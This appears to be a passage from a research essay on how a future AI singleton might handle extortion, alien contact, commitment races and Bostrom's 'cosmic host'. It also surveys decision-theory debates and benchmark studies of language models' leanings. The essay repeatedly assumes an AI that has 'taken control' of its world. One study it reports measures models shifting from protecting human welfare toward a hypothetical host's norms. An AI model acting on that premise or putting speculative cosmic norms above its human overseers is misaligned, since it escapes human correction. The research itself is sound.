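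How much a singleton can lose to threats also depends on its values. An agent that hates suffering can lose almost without limit, because others can always create more. An agent that wants statues can lose much less if nobody else was going to build any, since others can only refuse to build them or destroy those they have. If such a singleton loses only 1 on average when others threaten it, but still gains 2 from each threat it makes, *d* would have to be twice *s* before it had an evidential reason to stop.

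## Meeting expanding alien civilizations later

A singleton that spreads through space may one day meet another civilization that is doing the same. The two could then attack, inspect and trade with each other directly, so even a singleton that follows causal decision theory and cares only about its own galaxies has a reason to prepare for neighbours who might want them. This reason rests on the empirical claims that other civilizations are expanding, that some are close enough to meet, and that meeting them would be dangerous.

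### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when contact might happen. The paper calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Civilizations like ours cannot arise inside a region that a grabby civilization controls.

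The argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. If life has to get through *n* "hard steps", such as the origin of life itself, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, then the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long, so nearly all civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early by proposing that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization like ours can only appear before they do.

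One of the three parameters in Hanson and colleagues' model is the power *n*, which determines how steeply the rate of new civilizations rises over time. It can be estimated from Earth's timeline. If Earth saw *e* hard steps in its 5.4 billion habitable years, the steps should divide that time into gaps of about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years each. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, while about 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of *n* and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

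A second parameter, a timescale, determines how common grabby civilizations are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilizations begin. This works even if our descendants never become grabby. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high one could jump there, without actually jumping.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion. If grabby civilizations spread slowly, we should see their regions as patches in the sky much larger than the full moon. If they spread almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after they become visible, so few observers see them coming. We see no such patches, so Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

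On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the wait in two of the scenarios Hanson and colleagues simulated.

| Scenario | 1% chance of contact within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
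|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

### Is anyone coming?

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt Hanson and colleagues' model and found that the chance of meeting grabby (expanding) civilizations depends heavily on how one reasons from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours many civilizations, since a universe with many tends to contain more observers in our position. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as a random pick from some class of observers, so it favours worlds where our situation is typical of that class. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA with a class of civilizations that are not yet grabby.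 Cook used the same rule and class but reached the opposite conclusion from theirs.

| Way of reasoning | Weight on our being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | under 0.1% |
| SSA, civilizations not yet grabby | 85% |
| SSA, all observers | 89% |
| Non-causal decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% |
| Non-causal decision theory, average utilitarian | 89% |

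These figures use the middle of Cook's three sets of starting assumptions. The last two measure how far an agent should act as if it were alone, and are not probabilities. A universe with more civilizations has more agents in our exact position, so the same choice gets made in more places, and a total utilitarian who rejects CDT gives that universe more weight. An average utilitarian cares about our share of all the welfare there is, which is small in a crowded universe. Cook prefers this way of reasoning to the others. An unusual decision theory can therefore still affect whether an agent plans for contact, even though contact doesn't require one.

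Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Cook's result came from its starting assumptions. Cook's median for the longest time any planet stays habitable was about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. If no planet stays habitable for long, humans are not very early, and no deadline is needed to explain their timing. Cook had also tried a median of 500 billion years, but 60% of the resulting weight was on worlds with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, too few to create a deadline.

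Cook found that even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), someone who was certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in our future. Astronomers may eventually find out whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, are habitable, and that could greatly change how likely such civilizations seem.

The hard-steps model is disputed, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does not use it. Kipping assumes only that galaxies start launching self-spreading machines at a constant rate after some date, and that the machines travel at a given speed. If *X* is the average number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies reached is 1 − *e*^(−*X*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light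 and launches start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by today. By the formula, a rate ten times higher would have filled 99.9% of it. If the machines travel at close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would have filled half.

Our galaxy appears untouched, so expansions may be so rare that we will never meet one. The rate has to fall within a fairly narrow range for one to be on its way but not yet here. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Kipping regards the tiny rate that fits our observations as unexplained fine-tuning. The coincidence is less strange in Hanson's model, where the power law produces a long period when little happens and then a short one in which the universe fills up, according to the talk summary in the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model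 of Grabby Aliens*.

Expanding civilizations may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread quietly, which would make an empty sky much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that they could not estimate the speed of expansion if it were hard to see. But the time until contact depends less on speed than one might expect, because halving the speed in their model also halves the typical distance between civilizations.

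Cook finds a negligible chance that a grabby civilization will reach Earth in the next thousand years, even under the self-indication assumption.

### Would contact mean war?

Hanson and colleagues do not predict what happens when two grabby civilizations meet. The civilizations might fight over territory or keep peaceful borders. One might even trigger a vacuum collapse soon after its birth, causing destruction that spreads outward at the speed of light.

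Cook uses a toy model of all-out war, in which every civilization fights for the whole region and the winner takes everything it could have reached without rivals. On average, the war leaves everyone with less. A total utilitarian who thinks such a war is likely enough should therefore act as if there were no aliens, because its choices would achieve more in an empty universe. Cook offers this only as an illustration, and whether anyone would start such a war depends on whether attacking benefits the attacker.

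In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of that question. Millidge considers two civilizations that have the best technology known physics allows, each using all the energy of its own galaxy. The galaxies are neighbours, 2.5 million light years apart, which makes attacking as easy as possible.

An attacker that coordinated lasers across its whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the lasers would need about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is hundreds of times too short.) The target gets no warning, since nothing travels faster than the beam. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker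 can hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but has almost no chance of hitting a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light can carry sensors and steer towards a target as they approach, but they arrive later than the light from their launch. At 90% of the speed of light, a journey of 2.5 million light years takes nearly 2.8 million years, so a defender who sees the launch has almost 280,000 years to prepare. Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can use lasers to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker spent launching it.

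Invasion fleets do worst because they have to slow down at the end of the journey, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years as they did. They must also carry their braking equipment for the entire journey and then, with no hope of resupply, fight an opponent that has a whole galaxy's industry.

A careful defender would move its population and industry away from stars and planets into billions of mobile habitats. It would also watch for incoming objects, keep hidden weapons for a counterattack, and destroy any self-replicating machines that got through. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources against such a defender than it could gain, and that most galaxies would stay with whoever settled them first. The exception is the spiteful agent, which values destruction for its own sake.

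These conclusions apply to civilizations that are equally advanced and have had time to prepare. A civilization confined to one planet, like ours, would be an easy target. In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Sandberg likewise lists a defender's advantage among the things that could prevent war in space, but adds nearly equal technology and flat borders. Two civilizations that start at the same time and expand at the same speed meet along a flat border. If one starts earlier, the border curves around the younger one, which then faces its neighbour on several sides. In Hanson's simulations, civilizations that start late tend to end up in small gaps between older and larger ones, and an AI from Earth could be in that position. A larger neighbour would find it hard to use its size, though, because most of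 its galaxies would be very far from the border.

Sandberg also thinks that mutually assured destruction, which deterred the nuclear powers during the Cold War, does not work at large enough scales. A scorched-earth policy might work better, because an invader has nothing to gain from a defender that would destroy its resources before giving them up.

### Attacking out of fear

A civilization that wants nothing from its neighbour might still attack because it fears what the neighbour will do later. Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated it with two civilizations on a flat map. Each civilization's technology level rises along an S-shaped curve at its own pace, and that level determines how far the civilization can see and strike. At each step, one randomly chosen civilization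 attacks, hides or does nothing. An attack destroys any weaker civilization within range, and the victim loses 1 point. The attacker's score for attacking varies between −0.2 and 0.1, and a negative score mainly represents moral reluctance.

About half of all actions were attacks when attacking earned a reward, because the stronger civilization kept attacking the weaker one. The share was about a quarter when attacking brought neither a reward nor a penalty, and attacks became rare when they were penalized.

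Kuusela and Roy then considered a strong civilization whose weaker neighbour might overtake it. If attacking carries no penalty, the strong civilization always attacks. If attacking carries a penalty of 0.1, its behaviour depends on how it models the neighbour. When it expects the neighbour to act at random, it attacks more often the more certain it is that the neighbour will overtake it. When it models the neighbour as a rational agent that is equally reluctant to attack, it never attacks, because such a neighbour would gain nothing by attacking later.

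In the last experiment, each civilization was reluctant to attack but thought there was a 50% chance that the other was willing to. The stronger civilization attacked in up to 23% of runs when it was fairly sure the other would overtake it. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the true rate could be far lower. The weaker civilization hid in 30–50% of runs, whereas it had almost never hidden when it knew the other's motives.

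This simulation leaves out most of what protects a defender in Millidge's analysis. In it, attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, each side knows where the other is, and the two cannot communicate. The simulation best fits a case where one civilization discovers another that still lives on a few planets. Two galaxy-wide civilizations would have much less to gain from striking first, but they could be just as unsure of each other's motives.

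### Extortion behind strong defences

Wiblin points out that an attacker with a particular aim could probably achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating. But negotiations can include threats, and a civilization that cannot conquer its neighbour may still be able to extort it. In the statue game, the issuer of the threat creates the suffering in its own region, so the target's defences cannot prevent it. Scorched earth can also serve as a threat if the neighbour cares about what would be destroyed.

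A singleton may also value something that it cannot move or hide. If it wants to preserve the original Earth, scattering its habitats across the galaxy would not protect the planet from a laser. A neighbour that already had such a laser could destroy Earth with a millisecond of its output, so even a small chance that the singleton would concede could make the threat worthwhile, unless the singleton could strike back.

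Strong defences can even make extortion safer for the extortionist. A nearby rival that could retaliate would normally make a threat riskier, but not if the extortionist's defences can stop the retaliation. If no civilization could conquer another, there would be fewer wars, but others could do little to stop a civilization from threatening to harm things in its own territory.

Contact also allows extortion between agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT). The threatener can send a demand, see whether the target concedes, and, if it refuses, carry out the threat in front of other neighbours so that they take the next one seriously. The target cannot dismiss the threat on the grounds that its choice has no effect on the threatener.

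On the other hand, contact makes some remedies easier. An issuer of threats that can inspect its target can discover a surrogate goal, whereas a distant one would have to guess it. The two sides can also sign treaties and trade. Sandberg expects them to trade information or services, since shipping raw materials would cost more than the materials are worth, and notes that deals are difficult when the parties cannot act at the same time. Sending a question and receiving an answer between galaxies 2.5 million light years apart takes 5 million years.

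### Commitments made before contact

The singleton will probably have hundreds of millions of years to prepare for contact. Cook asks whether its designers' choices matter given this, and answers that they might, because some features of an AI may become permanent early on, such as its values, its decision theory and any commitments it makes. If so, designers might be able to reduce the chance of conflict with civilizations that their AI will not meet for a billion years. If the AI can revise all of these features later, and would revise them well, its designers can do little.

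Distance is one reason for an AI to fix its policies early. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a civilization with a million galaxies would have a radius of about 500 million light years. An outpost on the border that asked the centre for instructions would wait about a billion years for the reply. Hanson's model does not assume that such a civilization has a common government. To remain a single agent, the AI would have to give its outposts the same goals and bargaining policies before sending them out. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast similarly suggests that humanity might want to settle what should hold for all its descendants before they are too far apart to coordinate.

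An AI might also fix its policies early to gain an advantage, as in a commitment race. In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end, two AIs go to war because each has resolved to punish a different kind of unfair demand. They made their commitments long before they met, so they could not have discovered the problem by talking to each other.

Expanding civilizations could try to predict each other before they meet. Cook suggests that grabby civilizations may simulate many younger ones to learn about the values and behaviour of those they might later meet. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would also have reason to do this, to prepare. It might also make a commitment now to influence a neighbour that will later observe it, because that influence is causal. But it would see no point in trying to influence commitments that others make before any signal from it reaches them.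 An agent that rejects CDT might try, if it thought the others were predicting it. Until the first signal arrives, such agents are bargaining acausally, even though they will eventually meet.

The two sides may change from one kind of dealing to the other at different times. Suppose a civilization a billion light years away starts expanding towards us at three-quarters of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships about 330 million years later. An AI here could study it throughout those 330 million years, and might start before anyone there had seen any sign of us. If the civilization expanded at 99% of the speed of light, the AI would have only about 10 million years. Seeing the other side first helps an AI prepare its defences, but may put it at a disadvantage in bargaining if the other side has already made a binding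 commitment and the AI has not.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that a new superintelligence may have to consider far more than the civilizations it might later meet. The cosmos may have a "host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. These could be advanced civilizations or AIs elsewhere, the simulators of our world, or a god. If the host has norms, Bostrom thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects them. An AI that served only human interests and insisted on human norms everywhere might behave badly towards beings far more powerful than itself.

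This resembles acausal normalcy, but the host might have more ways to enforce its norms. Neighbours could use force, simulators could reward or punish the AI directly, and agents too far away to do either could withhold cooperation.

Critics have objected to the chain of assumptions behind the argument. A host has to exist, its members have to agree on enough to have norms, and those norms have to cover what a newcomer does in its own region. The AI or its designers must also be able to work out the norms and have some reason to follow them. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The assumptions are probably not independent, since civilizations that had already met would find it easier to agree on norms and to enforce them.

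Under the grabby aliens model, the second assumption looks doubtful for hosts made up of ordinary civilizations, because most of them would not have met yet and could share norms only if they had reached them separately by reasoning. If Cook's SSA results are right, there may be no such civilizations within reach, and the host would have to consist of simulators or of agents we can never meet. Working out what they want is at least as hard as working out who might be threatening us from a distance.

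An AI that took the possibility seriously could put off irreversible decisions while it learned more, instead of obeying norms it could only guess at. Sandberg suggests that humanity should also take a long time to reflect once it is safe from extinction. Waiting would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only a tiny fraction.

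## How far philosophers and language models accept the decision theory

A singleton that followed causal decision theory (CDT) might still fear simulators and prepare for alien neighbours. But it would see no point in cooperating with agents it could never affect, and it could ignore extortion by agents that only model it. Such cooperation and extortion matter only for an AI that rejects CDT, or at least has doubts about it. Philosophers have disagreed about CDT for decades, and researchers have recently started to test how far language models accept it.

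### A divided profession

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 professional philosophers who answered Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists who answered were less evenly split, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

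The usual argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it held. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a version with two transparent boxes. An agent that sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other can get all of it by taking both. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent should leave the thousand, because if FDT recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left the million-dollar box empty. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the agent can see that the box is full.

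Causal decision theory (CDT) is harder to defend in a version of Newcomb's problem where the second box is known to be empty. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case, with a 99% reliable predictor and an opaque box that may contain $1,000,000. CDT is indifferent between taking only the opaque box and taking both, because the second box adds nothing. Yet agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, while agents who take both get $10,000. A causal decision theorist can insist that the choice makes no difference to the money, but would probably still take only the opaque box in case CDT is wrong.

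Schwarz also thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours. Jack Spencer, reviewing the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, is less sure and suggests that realistic versions might occur in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Such situations would be more common for an AI, because others can copy its code and run it to see what it does.

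### Functional decision theory and winning

Someone can reject CDT without accepting FDT, which has problems of its own. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have the child, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

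Schwarz's more technical objection is that nobody has explained how to do the calculation FDT requires. An FDT agent has to ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. But the output of a procedure for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT recommends taking one box, then the supposition that it recommends taking two implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is *the kind of agent* who takes two boxes, which is at least possible.

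The gap matters a good deal for a singleton that deals with unfamiliar agents. Two identical calculators must display the same sum when given the same inputs, but an alien AI's decision procedure may be only similar to the singleton's. FDT has no agreed rule for how much of the alien's behaviour the singleton should then treat as changing along with its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison: among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, though those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because fewer blackmailers try. But he adds that if somebody were rewarding CDT agents and punishing FDT agents, an engineer would be wise to build a CDT agent. A commenter objects that an FDT agent could never face blackmail from a perfect predictor, so the first comparison is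 impossible. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally that several possible meanings of "winning" don't tell an agent which theory to follow. If winning means avoiding strategies that are certain to leave the agent worse off, it can do that with almost any beliefs and many different rules. If it means using whatever has worked best so far, good results are guaranteed only when the agent can try again as often as it likes and see how each attempt turned out. A good past record justifies confidence only if the same mechanisms are still at work. If winning means giving the answers that seem right in familiar puzzles, the theory is being judged by intuition rather than performance. They conclude that the choice has to rest partly on principles that people accept on reflection, such as a preference for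 simpler hypotheses.

### The evidentialist's wager

If nobody can settle which decision theory is right, an agent may have to act while unsure. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist in a large universe should usually follow EDT even if it is far more confident in CDT. In their main example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B.

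| | Ten doses in B | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both | 11 lives | 1 life |

Under EDT, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both boxes saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only B. If an agent has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights each difference by its credence, it compares 0.088 lives with 0.99 and takes both boxes. It would take only B if the difference under EDT were more than 11.25 times as large.

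Now suppose *N* other agents face the same problem, and each becomes one percentage point more likely to take only B if this agent does. They don't count under CDT because the agent has no effect on them. Under EDT, the stakes rise to 8.8 × (1 + 0.01*N*) lives, which is enough when *N* is above 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number conservative, given Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

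The argument assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with a pair of cases. In the first, a million lives are at stake according to EDT but only a stick of gum according to CDT, and taking one box seems right. In the second, the stakes are reversed and taking both boxes seems right, although each theory gives the same recommendation as before. In an experiment that some of them helped to run, people were also more willing to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging leads to a regress, because an agent needs some rule for weighing decision theories and should presumably be uncertain about that rule too. They assume the problem has a solution but don't offer one.

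Hedging also requires a common scale for the stakes. Finding one is notoriously difficult for moral theories, since a theory about rights and a theory about welfare may have no shared unit. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier for EDT and CDT, which disagree only about which probabilities to use, so an agent can give each outcome the same value under both. This scale sometimes favours CDT. Suppose an agent can get $10,000 for charity from one box and perhaps $20,000 from the other. It has an evil twin who always makes the same choice, plays for half as much, and gives the winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The difference in expected value between the two acts is then $10,000 under CDT and $4,800 under EDT.

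Some agents elsewhere might tend to do the opposite of whatever this one does. MacAskill and colleagues point out that these opposite-acting agents would cancel the effect only if they balanced the similar agents almost exactly. If they outnumbered the similar agents, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT.

An infinite universe makes the wager stronger but less secure. It would contain infinitely many copies of the agent, who would save infinitely many lives whichever option they all chose, so the totals are equal in ordinary arithmetic. MacAskill and colleagues instead use a rule on which one act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every sufficiently large region around the agent. Under EDT, the advantage of taking only B grows without limit as the region expands, while under CDT the advantage of taking both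 stays at one life. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough to favour taking only B, a result so strong that it might cast doubt on the rule.

The rule also has a known defect, which is that its verdict can change if the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places. An agent that rejects this and makes some other plausible assumptions has to conclude that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that an agent that wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably end up with a view that supports the wager.

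The wager is a weaker argument for evidential cooperation than for taking only B in the example with the cures, where an altruist is glad whenever a similar agent does the same. If DiGiovanni is right that a singleton correlates mainly with agents who share its values, EDT recommends against helping agents with different values, and the wager gives a CDT agent no reason to help them either.

The wager may matter more for threats. In the statue game, an EDT singleton concedes if the probability it assigns to the threat's existence passes a threshold. A singleton that hedges concedes if that probability multiplied by its credence in EDT passes the same threshold. With an issuer that is right 95% of the time and suffering a thousand times worse than in the original example, the threshold was 0.06%. A hedging singleton that saw a 1% chance of such a threat would concede if its credence in EDT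 were above about 6%. It would have to be very nearly certain of CDT to be safe from this kind of extortion.

Credence in FDT instead favors refusing threats, as long as few issuers threaten agents who refuse. MacAskill and colleagues extend their wager to FDT as an alternative to CDT, but the wager does not settle what an agent should do when EDT and FDT disagree.

### What language models answer

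Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024 to find out how well language models reason about them and which decision theories the models favour. According to the research group Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, comes from a team at Redwood Research and has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, for example by asking whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

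The dataset's creators found that models with higher capability scores also tend to favour EDT over CDT, and Anthropic found the same when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. But EDT and the logical theories agree on nearly all the questions, so this preference for EDT could just as well be a preference for FDT. It seems to be for FDT, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked to name a theory, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

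Less formal tests gave similar results. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, would take one box. A follow-up in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on several puzzles. They took one box and chose to smoke in the smoking-lesion problem. FDT recommends this combination, whereas CDT recommends taking both boxes and the standard version of EDT recommends not smoking.

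In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one third. The self-indication assumption gives the same answer, and an AI that applied it consistently might be easy for simulators to threaten. But a model can give the popular answer to a famous puzzle without applying the assumption anywhere else.

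Among philosophers, specialists favour two-boxing the most, so the link between capability and EDT in language models may not mean that better reasoners come to reject CDT. The models may instead have picked up the views of the people who write most about the subject online. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some models call the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong and rare among academic philosophers.

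### What training rewards

Models also learn by trial and error, and this can push them towards CDT. Suppose an AI plays Newcomb's problem many times and takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows only *p*, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box then earns *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The AI therefore learns to lower *p* until it always takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 each time.

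Bell and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind for AIs that learn to estimate the value of each act. Such an AI can settle only on a policy whose every act is the best one available given that policy. Always taking one box fails this test here, because an occasional departure would earn an extra $1,000. In some Newcomb-like environments, the AI cannot settle on any optimal policy, and in some it may never settle at all. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises the set-up to environments that run a copy of the AI to determine how it would behave in a different history, such as one in which it had never received a reward. It notes that one-boxing is clearly optimal when Newcomb's problem takes this form. An AI can thus learn to two-box even though the best policy is to one-box.

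What the AI learns depends heavily on the details of the environment. If the predictor foresaw each separate choice with 99% accuracy, taking one box would earn the AI far more, and it would learn to do that.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* looked for such an effect in a language model, Kimi K2.6. After reinforcement learning in games against a copy of itself, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Because training on particular games changed the model's answers to abstract questions, it is risky to predict a future AI's decision theory from today's models, especially if later AIs learn more from dealing with one another and less from human writing.

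### Attitudes to cosmic norms

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tested whether models would put the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host ahead of human interests. In 30 science-fiction and mythological scenarios, the models had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. In some runs they first read a superintelligence's "constitution", which assigned a 90% probability to the host's existence and drew heavily on evidential cooperation.

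| Model | Change in choices for the host, in percentage points | Change towards EDT on Newcomb-like questions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 | +12 |
| GPT-5.1 | a fall | +6 |

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18% of scenarios, more often than the Claude or GPT models. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly protected humans, and GPT-5.1 mostly tried to reduce suffering. After reading the constitution, Opus 4.5 chose human welfare less often, switching mostly to reducing suffering and seldom to the host's norms.

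Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, after reading a second constitution that didn't mention aliens or simulations and kept only the reasoning about choosing policies for similar agents. This suggests that the model was responding to the decision theory and not just to the cosmic setting. But the second constitution also lacked a rule that put preventing severe suffering first. That rule had turned several models against the host in a scenario where trillions of simulated minds were suffering. One of them, a version of Qwen3, reasoned that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperation.

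These results are tentative because most rest on three runs per model, and language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists 106 further runs on 81 attitude questions, but a change in stated attitude doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came to recognise EDT more readily without applying it to the scenarios. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that a constitution gave the host a 90% chance of existing, when the figure was 10%, and accused the other models of hallucinating.

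### Would an AI correct its own decision theory?

Current models change their answers after a few pages of text or a little training, so those answers are weak evidence of what an AI that has taken over its world would think about decision theory. Such an AI would presumably have considered the subject far more carefully than any human, but that may not lead it to a different theory, because it would use its current theory to judge whether to change.

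An AI that follows CDT would commit to taking one box before a prediction is made, but not after. If it rewrites itself at noon, it should take one box from a predictor that examines it at one o'clock, but both from a predictor that examined it at eleven, since the rewrite came too late to affect that prediction. Agents beyond the AI's reach are always like the earlier predictor, because nothing the AI does can affect them. It could improve itself by CDT's standards many times and never find a reason to cooperate with them.

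An AI that follows EDT, by contrast, has a reason to keep following it, because it would regard switching to CDT as evidence that similar agents were also switching and would no longer help it.

An AI with a false scientific theory would eventually make a prediction that failed, but a mistaken decision theory may never produce such a failure. A CDT singleton that ignores distant agents sees exactly what it expected, and an EDT singleton that uses a tenth of its galaxies to benefit distant agents who give nothing back sees no evidence that it was wrong.

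The wager helps only an AI that regards decision theory as an open question. Such an AI would still need a rule for weighing the theories, which would come from its designers or its training. If an AI's decision theory is just a pattern in how it chooses, it might have no beliefs about decision theory to revise. In either case, the AI could permanently keep the way of making decisions it had when it took control.

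## Whether this gives conflict research a purpose under a single AI

If an AI keeps making decisions the way it did when it took control, the people who build it may have the last chance to influence how it deals with distant agents. They might need research on conflict for this, or ordinary safety work might be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that studies how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, is a good test case. It works on harmful propensities in AI systems and on "cooperation failures between them". Such failures require at least two AIs, but the AIs could be in different galaxies.

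### What the Center works on

Most of the Center's work in late 2026 falls under two agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and one on the personas of language models.

DiGiovanni leads the SPI work and set out three strands of it in April 2026. In the first, researchers test current models for cases where a model endorses a commitment that would rule out SPIs later, even if a user asked for it, or rejects an SPI because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives. They are starting with simple chats and plan to move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The second strand is conceptual and should lead to a pitch to technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. The third prepares for AI assistants to do much of the research. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs,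 so the Center is building a benchmark to learn which tasks it can trust them with.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), very limited capacity is holding back the SPI work. Of the eight research fellows that summer, six worked on personas and only one on SPIs.

In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (November 2026) says the programme aims to have the AIs we can influence use SPIs, and to have the agents they bargain with be willing to take part. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to be better than we are at putting SPIs into practice, partly because they can bind themselves more reliably. The work is therefore mostly to make sure that nobody takes away their chance to do so. They are more likely to lose that chance if AI companies pay little attention to SPIs, or if the companies' AIs are not especially good at reasoning about them.

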